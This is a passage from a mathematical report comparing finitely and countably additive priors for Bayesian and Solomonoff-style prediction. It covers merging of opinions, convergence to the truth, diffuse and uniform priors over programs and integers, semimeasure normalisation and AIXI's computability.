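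The prior that gives A a probability of 1/2 and spreads the rest over late changes has no such approximations. It gives the event "a 0 appears eventually" probability 1/2, but it gives every finite run of 1s probability 1. Every finite-data event therefore has probability 0 or 1, and none closely approximates the event that a 0 appears eventually.

For finitely additive probabilities P and Q, Pomatto and colleagues call Q compatible with P if, whenever P's probabilities for a sequence of events go to 0, Q's do too. P and Q merge if their probabilities conditional on the data converge to each other in probability. The paper proves that P merges with every compatible Q exactly when P is an extreme point of the set of finitely additive probabilities that agree with P on finite-data events. This means that P is not a weighted average of two different members of the set. Equivalently, every event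 can be approximated arbitrarily well under P by finite-data events.

We can see as follows why a P that is not an extreme point fails to merge.

1. Suppose P = αQ + (1 − α)R, where α is between 0 and 1 and Q and R are different members of the set. Both are compatible with P, because P(E) is at least αQ(E) and at least (1 − α)R(E) for every event E.
2. All three give any data x the same probability, so conditioning on x leaves the weights α and 1 − α unchanged. Therefore P(E | x) − Q(E | x) = (1 − α)(R(E | x) − Q(E | x)).
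3. Choose an event E with Q(E) ≠ R(E), and average the difference over all strings x of n bits, weighted by their probabilities. The average is (1 − α)(R(E) − Q(E)) for every n.
4. This number is fixed and is not 0. If P merged with Q, the average would go to 0.

For the other direction, Pomatto and colleagues use a 1976 theorem by Detlef Plachky. It implies that P is an extreme point exactly when finite-data events can approximate every event with arbitrarily small error under P. Any disagreement between P and a compatible Q then reduces to disagreement about finite-data events. P and Q have countably additive counterparts with the same finite-data probabilities, and Blackwell and Dubins's theorem applies to those counterparts.

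### A credence that never moves

The theorem explains why some questions stay open forever. Suppose we give a probability of 1/2 to a countably additive fair coin and spread the other 1/2 over the computable sequences according to the symmetric prior. The coin gives probability 0 to the sequence being computable, and the symmetric prior gives it probability 1. Both give any string x of n bits probability 2^(−n). After x, the probability that the sequence is computable is therefore

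(1/2 × 2^(−n)) / (1/2 × 2^(−n) + 1/2 × 2^(−n)) = 1/2.

This holds for every string, so no data can change our opinion. Someone certain of the fair coin has an opinion compatible with ours and makes the same predictions, but our probabilities for computability will always differ by 1/2.

Under countable additivity, we expect to find the answer to the same question. Suppose we replace the symmetric prior with countably additive weights that give every computable sequence a positive probability. If the data follow a sequence with weight 2^(−20), the odds in favour of computability after n bits are at least 2^(n−20) to one, which is 1,024 to one after thirty bits. If the data come from the coin, our probabilities merge with those of someone certain of the coin, so our probability of computability goes to 0.

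Some finitely additive opinions that are not countably additive do merge with every compatible opinion. Pomatto and colleagues show that their method for matching a countably additive probability on every finite string can produce such opinions. Applied to the fair coin, the method yields an extreme point that assigns probability 1 to the sequence being computable. The fair coin is not compatible with this opinion, because it assigns that event probability 0. Two people who hold these opinions could watch the same data forever and make the same predictions, yet their probabilities that the sequence is computable would still differ by 1.

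Pomatto and colleagues connect merging to the problem of exposing a fake expert. A tester asks a forecaster to announce an opinion and may reject it depending on the data. If the forecaster may announce any opinion that fits Savage's axioms, an ignorant forecaster can cheat on every test that an honest expert expects to pass with a probability of at least 95 per cent. By randomising the announcement, the ignorant forecaster can pass with a probability as close to 95 per cent as they like, whatever the data are. If the tester only accepts opinions that merge with all compatible ones, then for some of these tests every strategy for cheating is sure to fail on some finite sequence of data.

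### Belief in the true hypothesis

With a few rival hypotheses and repeated observations, beliefs can converge to the truth without countable additivity. Savage proved such a result in 1954, and *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* notes that it needs only a finitely additive version of the weak law of large numbers. Suppose a coin lands on 1 with probability either 0.5 or 0.9, and we give each possibility a probability of 1/2. If 0.9 is correct, each flip gives on average about 0.53 bits of evidence for it, so after forty flips we can expect odds of around two million to one in its favor. The probability of a misleading result after n flips involves only those n flips, so it goes to 0 as n grows, with or without countable additivity.

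A prior converges to the truth in probability if, for every event E, the probability of E given the first n bits approaches 1 if E is true and 0 if it is false. In a thesis chapter and then a 2021 article, Nielsen proves that a prior does so exactly when events that depend on only finitely many bits approximate every event.

One direction of the proof is short. Let C_n be the finite-data event that the probability of E after n bits is at least 1/2. Whenever exactly one of E and C_n occurs, the person's probability for E is wrong by at least 1/2. If the prior converges, the chance of such an error goes to 0, so C_n approximates E. In the other direction, if a finite-data event C approximates E, then once the data determine whether C occurred, belief about E is on average almost as accurate as knowledge of C.

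Pomatto and colleagues found the same condition for merging. So someone whose probabilities are finitely additive expects to learn the truth about everything, in this sense, exactly when they would come to agree with everyone whose opinion is compatible with theirs.

Even when beliefs converge in probability, a person can become permanently certain of the wrong hypothesis. In an example from *Essays on Learning and Induction*, half of the prior is a fair coin. The other half, which is diffuse, gives probability 1 to the sequence containing exactly one 1 but probability 0 to every particular position for it. (The diffuse half must also give every set of positions probability 0 or 1, so it is far from an even spread.) After ten 0s, the odds are 1,024 to one that there is exactly one 1. Suppose a 1 then appears at step 11 and every later bit is 0. The diffuse half gave a 1 at step 11 probability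 0, so the person becomes certain of the fair coin and stays certain, even after a million more 0s.

The same thing happens wherever the single 1 appears. The person gives probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that the sequence contains exactly one 1, but in every sequence where this is true, they end up certain that it is false. Convergence in probability still holds because, at any fixed step, the diffuse half of the prior assigns probability 1 to the event that the single 1 has not yet appeared.

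To exclude such cases, Nielsen considers a stronger standard, almost uniform convergence, which requires that for any small probability ε, beliefs approach the truth at a common rate in all sequences outside some event with probability less than ε. He proves that this requires the approximation property and a limited form of countable additivity. Under this limited form, the probability that belief in an event ever rises above a given level must be the limit of the probability that it does so within n steps. The example violates this condition because belief in "not exactly one 1" is certain to rise above 0.9 at some point, but the probability that it does so within n steps never exceeds 1/2.

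The failure disappears if the prior also gives each position of the single 1 a positive probability. Suppose we leave half of the prior diffuse, reduce the coin's share to 1/4, and divide the remaining 1/4 among the possible positions of the single 1, with a fraction 1/(n(n + 1)) going to step n. When the 1 appears at step 11, the odds are then about 16 to one in favour of exactly one 1, and every further 0 doubles them.

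### Certainty of one's own success

Convergence theorems are one reason to adopt countable additivity, but they usually show only that a person converges to the truth with probability 1 according to that person's own prior. Juhl and Kelly (1994), in *Realism, Convergence, and Additivity*, describe a coherent agent who fails to find the truth about a simple universal hypothesis in uncountably many possible worlds. The agent fails even though it never gives the hypothesis probability 0 before the data refute it, and even though a trivial method succeeds in every world. It is still "almost surely" right, because it gives the worlds where it fails a combined probability of 0. Juhl and Kelly point out that this guarantee depends on countable additivity.

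An example constructed for this report has the same features. Let H be the hypothesis that every even-numbered bit is 1. The agent assigns H probability 1/2 and, if H is true, treats the odd-numbered bits as fair coin flips. If H is false, the agent assigns probability 0.9 to each odd-numbered bit being 1, and probability 1/(n(n + 1)) to the first even-numbered 0 appearing in the nth pair of bits.

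Suppose H is true and the odd-numbered bits all happen to be 1 as well. After n pairs, the odds against H are 1.8^n/(n + 1) to one, or about 6,000 to one after twenty pairs, and they keep growing. The same happens in every world where H is true and more than three quarters of the odd-numbered bits are 1s in the long run. Someone who believed H until an even-numbered 0 appeared would be right in all of these worlds.

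Under countable additivity, the agent can ignore such worlds, because fair flips have probability 1 of landing on 1 half the time in the long run. But a finitely additive prior can give every finite string the same probability as fair flips do and still be certain that nine tenths of the odd-numbered bits will be 1s. An agent that uses this prior for the case where H is true gives H a probability of 1/2, yet is certain that its belief in H will go to 0 if H is true.

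Gordon Belot's 2013 paper "Bayesian Orgulity" (orgulity means pride) turned the convergence theorems into an objection to Bayesianism. As Nielsen explains, failure to converge is the typical outcome for some hypotheses, yet by the theorems a Bayesian must be certain of success. Take, for example, the countably additive prior that divides its probability between a fair coin and the computable sequences. After any data, a long enough run of 0s would raise the probability of computability above 0.9, and a long enough irregular stretch would lower it below 0.1. If a sequence alternates between the two forever, the probability never settles. Such sequences are typical in the topological sense that, however the data begin, some continuation causes another swing. Yet the prior assigns probability 0 to the set of all such sequences.

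*Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022) describes Belot as complaining that Bayesianism puts people in a straitjacket by requiring them to believe that they will converge. Adam Elga replied in 2016 that this is true only under countable additivity. Someone with a finitely additive prior can give a positive probability to their own failure to converge. The prior that combines a fair coin with the symmetric prior is an extreme case, because anyone who holds it knows in advance that they will never learn whether the sequence is computable.

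I think Elga's reply answers the charge that coherence demands overconfidence. But modesty about one's convergence is not always an improvement. *Deceptive Credences* (2020) examines Elga's proposal in light of cases where a person's probability for a false hypothesis approaches 1. Such a person can't tell whether they are becoming certain of a truth or a falsehood. The prior with a single late 1 and the finitely additive version of the agent who considers H both have this defect. Anyone who could foresee this would have reason to distrust their future opinions, much as Dubins's failure of conglomerability gives people a reason to avoid information.

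### Good predictions without belief in any program

What does this mean for a diffuse prior over programs? Such a prior can predict exactly as M_U does, after rescaling M_U's probabilities for 0 and 1 so that they sum to one at each step. Let F be a diffuse prior of this kind, and let x be any data. For every program p,

F(p | x) = F(p and x)/F(x) ≤ F(p)/F(x) = 0,

because F(p) is 0 and F(x) is positive. No program ever gains any probability, however well it fits the data.

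F still predicts well because rescaling never lowers the probability of a string. F therefore gives every string at least as much probability as M_U does, so Solomonoff's bound applies. After a thousand 1s, F gives probability above 0.999999 to another 1, as U does. Together, the programs that print another 1 have nearly all the probability, although each has probability zero. In the earlier construction, each sequence eventually departs from the pattern in the data. So if the data are all 1s, a person with this prior predicts each 1 with growing confidence but remains certain that A is false and that the run will end, later than any step they name.

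Another diffuse prior, the symmetric one, gives the next bit probability 1/2 of being 1, as for a fair coin. Both priors are coherent, and both assign probability 0 to every program and probability 1 to the sequence being computable. We compare them by their logarithmic loss, which at each step is log₂(1/q) bits, where q is the probability the prior gave to the bit that occurred. On an endless run of 1s, F's total loss never exceeds 10 bits, because U has a 10-bit program for A. The symmetric prior's loss is one bit at every step, so its total reaches a million bits after a million 1s.

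Countable additivity alone doesn't guarantee good predictions either, since a prior that puts all its probability on a fair coin is countably additive and never learns. The guarantee for universal mixtures comes from giving every hypothesis a positive weight. A diffuse prior gives each hypothesis zero weight, so it learns only if we build the predictions we want into how it spreads its probability.

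## The choices that remain under either rule

Among other choices, the designer of a diffuse prior must decide how to spread probability over infinite sets of programs, and the designer of a universal prior must choose a reference machine.

| Choice | Countable additivity, with a universal prior | Finite additivity only, with a diffuse prior |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | a reference machine or a computable weight function | zero for each program, but many ways to spread probability over infinite sets |
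| Meaning of "uniform" | does not arise, since no uniform prior exists | density, shifts, remainders or a stricter condition |
| Sets without a density | the weights give every set a probability | extend the prior to them or leave them without one |
| Beliefs after data of probability zero | does not arise for finite data | conditional probabilities chosen separately |
| Missing probability of semimeasures | end of the history, imprecision or normalisation | the same, if the hypotheses are semimeasures |
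| Hypothesis class and symmetries | needed | needed |
| Discounting and ties | needed | needed |

### Several kinds of even spread

Lauwers (2009), in *The uniform distributions puzzle*, quotes a question from Joseph Kadane and Anthony O'Hagan. They ask how a statistician should answer a computer scientist who wants to know the probability that a random integer has some property, when every integer is equally likely.

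*Using Finitely Additive Probability* (Kadane and O'Hagan, 1995) gives an exact condition for extending probabilities from some sets to all sets. Whenever no number belongs to more of the sets A_1, …, A_t than of the sets B_1, …, B_u, the probabilities of the A sets must add up to no more than those of the B sets. Many priors meet this condition and treat the integers evenly in some sense.

Schirokauer and Kadane, in *Uniform Distributions on the Natural Numbers*, compare three such senses:

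- The prior agrees with natural density wherever density exists.
- Adding 1 to every member of a set leaves the set's probability unchanged.
- For every m, each remainder on division by m has probability 1/m.

A prior that respects density also respects shifts, and a prior that respects shifts treats remainders evenly. Neither implication holds in reverse.

For example, let G contain the run of n numbers starting at each square n², so 1, then 4 and 5, then 9 to 11, and so on. G has density 1/2, but a prior that respects shifts can give it any probability from 0 to 1. Spreading probability evenly over the nth run and taking a generalised limit as n grows gives G probability 1. A shift by one changes a set's share of the nth run by at most 1/n, so the limit respects shifts. Using the gaps between the runs instead gives G probability 0, and mixing the two priors gives every value in between.

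Respecting density still leaves a wide choice of priors. The share of the first n numbers that begin with the digit 1 keeps swinging between about 1/9 and 5/9 as n grows, and Lauwers (2010), in *Purely finitely additive measures are non-constructible objects*, notes that generalised limits of this share can take any value in that range. Other priors that respect density give values outside it. One is a generalised limit, as k grows, of the uniform distributions on the numbers from 10^k to 2 × 10^k − 1. A set with density d has about d × 10^k members among these numbers, so the limit agrees with density. But all these numbers begin with 1, so the prior gives that property probability 1. Using the numbers from 2 × 10^k to 10^(k+1) − 1 instead gives it probability 0.

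A stricter definition can narrow the choice. *Uniquely determined uniform probability on the natural numbers* proposes a condition called weak thinnability, which fixes a unique probability for every set in a certain domain, including some sets without a density. This may be a good answer for integers, but for programs the result still depends on how we number them.

### Why nobody can write down a full diffuse prior

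De Finetti wanted a probability for every set. The usual proofs that a diffuse prior can assign one rely on the axiom of choice. Under this axiom, every family of non-empty sets has a function that picks one member from each set, but the axiom provides no way to find that function. Lauwers proves that some axiom of this kind is needed to show that such a prior exists.

His proof concerns collections of infinite sets of whole numbers. Such a collection is Ramsey if some infinite set J has either all of its infinite subsets in the collection or none of them. A diffuse prior P defined on every set of whole numbers yields a collection that is not Ramsey.

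1. Let A be an infinite set with members n_0 < n_1 < n_2 < …. Block 0 runs from n_0 to n_1 − 1, block 1 from n_1 to n_2 − 1, and so on. Call A heavy if its even-numbered blocks have a combined probability above 1/2.
2. Removing n_0 from A makes the odd-numbered blocks even-numbered and the reverse, apart from finitely many numbers with probability 0. Unless the even-numbered blocks had a probability of exactly 1/2, this makes a heavy set light or a light set heavy.
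3. If they had exactly 1/2, the odd-numbered blocks have the other 1/2. Either blocks 1, 5, 9, … or blocks 3, 7, 11, … therefore have positive probability. Removing the members of A at both ends of those blocks merges them with the even-numbered blocks beside them. The smaller set is heavy, though A was not.
4. Every infinite set A thus has an infinite subset that differs from it in being heavy or not. No set J can meet the definition, so the collection of heavy sets is not Ramsey.

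Adrian Mathias showed in 1977 that the standard axioms of set theory cannot prove that such a collection exists if we replace the axiom of choice with a weaker axiom that allows only step-by-step choices. The weakened axioms therefore can't prove that P exists either. Lauwers concludes that no computer scientist could implement such a uniform distribution.

A designer can avoid non-constructibility by leaving some sets without a probability. Gardner and Price define a shift-invariant uniform probability on the whole numbers that does not cover every set. Prediction needs only the probability that a program's output begins with x, for each finite string x. For the even spread over inputs to U, these probabilities are ordinary limits and equal M_U(x). De Finetti's theorem allows a person to price only these events, so non-constructibility is an objection to complete diffuse priors but not to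 their predictions.

### After data of probability zero

Bayes' rule divides by the probability of the data, so it gives no answer when that probability is zero. A universal prior gives every finite string positive probability, as does a diffuse prior that makes the same predictions. Other diffuse priors give some finite strings zero probability.

Suppose a prior spreads half its probability evenly over the hypotheses that a sequence of 1s changes permanently to 0s after n steps. It spreads the other half evenly over the hypotheses that a single 0 appears after n steps and the 1s then resume. The data are a thousand 1s followed by a 0. One hypothesis from each half fits, and both had prior probability zero. What is the probability that the next bit is 0?

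If we approximate the prior by letting n run from 1 to N in both halves, the two hypotheses have equal weight, and the answer is 1/2 for every N above 1,000. If we instead let n run to N in the first half and to N² in the second, the hypothesis from the first half has weight 1/(2N) and the one from the second has weight 1/(2N²). The odds are then N to one, so the answer goes to 1 as N grows. Both procedures spread each half evenly in the limit.

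The designer therefore has to specify conditional probabilities along with the prior, as Pomatto and colleagues do for infinite sets of outcomes. Coherence permits any answer from 0 to 1 in this example.

### What a program can approximate

A program can approximate M_U(x) from below. Its estimates of M_U's predictions can rise or fall, but they converge. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) calls functions that can be approximated this way limit computable. One can stop the program at any time and use its current estimate, but without knowing how accurate it is.

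For arbitrary sets, however, *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* (Lopez-Wild, 2026) proves that no merely finitely additive probability is computable when a program receives each set as an endless list of facts about it. Suppose the listed facts are that the set contains 1, then 2, then 3 and so on. If this pattern continues for ever, the set contains every number and has probability 1 in de Finetti's lottery. The program must give an estimate within 1/2 of this after reading finitely many facts, but the next fact could be that the set contains nothing above a certain number, which would make its probability 0. With weights of 2^(−n), in contrast, knowing which of the first ten numbers are in the set fixes its probability to within 2^(−10).

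Lopez-Wild argues that nobody can have a duty to hold beliefs that no program could compute, so mere finite additivity cannot be a norm for limited agents. This argument doesn't favour M_U, which is also uncomputable and whose computable approximations face Neth's dilemma. The uncomputability result also depends on the format of the input, since a program that receives a finite description such as "the multiples of ten" can easily return the density.

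Whether predictions are computable depends on which diffuse prior we choose. The symmetric prior always predicts 1/2, which is trivial to compute. The even spread over inputs gives each string x the probability M_U(x), so its probabilities are exactly as hard to approximate as M_U.

### What to do with missing probability

M_U, treated as a probability over infinite sequences, violates both de Finetti's rule and Kolmogorov's because M_U(x) is greater than M_U(x0) + M_U(x1). Someone who insists on either rule has to decide what to do with the difference.

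One solution is to treat the missing probability as the chance that the sequence ends. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* proves that, once the total is scaled to 1, exactly one countably additive probability over both finite and infinite sequences matches the semimeasure in this way. According to Wyeth and Hutter, the mainstream reading for an agent is that the end of the sequence means death.

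*I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory* says its authors know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match an agent's chance of dying. It adds that histories are likely to end after simple strings, many of which have nothing to do with destruction. AIXI could also expect its hardware to be destroyed without expecting its percepts to end. I think these are good reasons not to treat the missing probability as a forecast of death.

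On the alternative reading, a hypothesis that stops printing has merely failed to make a prediction. Wyeth and Hutter treat the semimeasure as the set of all probability measures that give every event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. One can then evaluate a policy by its lowest expected value over this set. This pessimistic rule gives the same value as the death reading if rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward, because the worst continuation then gives no reward.

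In other cases the two readings can recommend different actions. In one of their examples, action 1 always pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a chance of 1/2 that the environment produces no percept then or later. With discount factors of 2^(−t), always taking action 1 is worth 1. The value of always taking action 2 depends on the reading:

- If the history ends and pays nothing more, the value is 2/3.
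- If the missing rewards take their worst possible value, which is 1 here, the value is 4/3.
- If we normalise, so that the missing probability goes to the percepts that the environment does predict, the value is 2.

The zero point of the reward scale also matters. If we subtract 1 from both rewards, then on the death reading always taking action 1 is worth 0 and always taking action 2 is worth 1/3, so the order of the two policies reverses. Adding a constant to all rewards is harmless only when the environment is a proper measure.

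Normalisation can be done in several ways. Suppose that after some data two hypotheses have equal weight. The first prints a 1 with probability 1/2 and otherwise stops. If it prints the 1, it then stops with probability 1/2 and otherwise prints 1s for ever. The second prints only 0s. The next bit is therefore 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 with probability 1/2, and the remaining 1/4 is the probability that there is no next bit.

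| Method | Probability of a 1 |
|---|---|
| Solomonoff's: rescale the two probabilities at each step | 1/3 |
| Keep only output that continues for ever, then rescale | 1/5 |
| Rescale each hypothesis separately, then average | 1/2 |

If we treat the missing quarter as imprecision, the probability of a 1 can be anything from 1/4 to 1/2. The second method gives a lower value because it also discards 1s that a hypothesis prints before stopping.

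Solomonoff's method has a practical advantage. According to *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, the normalised prior can learn to predict selected bits of a partly adversarial sequence, which the unnormalised prior cannot. But the normalised prior cannot be approximated from below. Its probabilities for all strings of a given length add up to 1, so lower bounds on all but one of them give an upper bound on the last. A program that approximated them from below could therefore compute them, but by Putnam's argument no computable predictor is universal.

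### Hypotheses, discounting and ties

Under either rule, the designer must choose a class of hypotheses. Leike and Hutter use every environment that a program can approximate from below, and consider it a rather weak assumption that the true environment is among them. The designer might prefer to admit only proper measures, which have no missing probability, but no algorithm can tell which programs compute them.

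The designer must also choose which symmetries the prior respects, and symmetry under flipped bits or under reordering limits what it can learn.

An agent also needs a way to weigh present rewards against later ones. Without one, there may be no best policy. Suppose the agent gets a single reward of 1 − 1/t if it first takes action 1 at step t. Waiting one more step always increases the reward, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. Discounting solves this problem, but the designer has to choose the rate. With a factor of 0.9 per step, a reward of 1 now is worth slightly more than a reward of 2 seven steps later. With a factor of 0.99, the later reward is worth nearly twice as much as the immediate one.

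If two actions are equally good, the agent can pick either. Leike and Hutter explain that detecting a tie is difficult, because approximate values that agree to a thousand decimal places may still differ at the next. This is one reason AIXI is not limit computable. They show that, with a suitable definition of value, a version of AIXI that accepts any policy within a small margin of the best is limit computable, though its designer has to choose the margin.

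### Infinitesimal weights

We could also give every program the same infinitesimal weight, greater than zero but smaller than every positive fraction. Wenmackers and Horsten develop this idea for de Finetti's lottery in *Fair Infinite Lotteries* (2010). They want every ticket to have a chance of winning, and a set's probability to depend on the chances of its members. To get this, they give up the requirement that relabelling the tickets makes no difference.

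They represent each new number by an infinite sequence of ordinary ones. For example, ticket 7's share of the first n tickets is zero until n reaches 7, then 1/7, 1/8, and so on. This sequence eventually falls below any positive fraction but never returns to zero, so it represents an infinitesimal.

Calculating with such sequences requires a rule for when two of them count as equal. A free ultrafilter supplies the rule by specifying which sets of positions count as "almost all" positions. For any set of positions, it includes either that set or its complement, and it never includes a finite set. For example, the share of even numbers among the first n is exactly 1/2 when n is even and slightly less when n is odd. The probability of an even number is therefore exactly 1/2 if the ultrafilter includes the set of even positions, and infinitesimally less if it includes the set of odd positions.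 Nothing about the lottery determines which ultrafilter to use. We also can't construct a free ultrafilter, because giving probability 1 to the sets in it and 0 to all others would produce a diffuse prior of the kind Lauwers's theorem covers.

Infinitesimals help with conditioning because one positive infinitesimal can be divided by another. In the example with a thousand 1s and a 0, the two surviving hypotheses now have definite odds. But the designer still has to decide whether the hypotheses' weights correspond to 1/(2N) and 1/(2N), or to 1/(2N) and 1/(2N²).

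Infinitesimal weights make no important difference to most predictions. If we spread them evenly over the programs and round each probability to the nearest real number, we get a diffuse prior. The original and rounded priors give the same predictions, up to an infinitesimal difference, after any data whose probability is not infinitesimal. The predictions therefore still depend on how we number the programs.

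Infinitesimal weights also fail to restore Solomonoff's guarantee, because the error bound for a source with weight w is (1/2) ln(1/w), which is larger than every ordinary number when w is infinitesimal. Suppose hypothesis A predicts only 1s and has an infinitesimal weight, and the rest of the prior weight is on a fair coin. Each observed 1 doubles the odds in favour of A, but the odds are still infinitesimal after any ordinary finite number of 1s.
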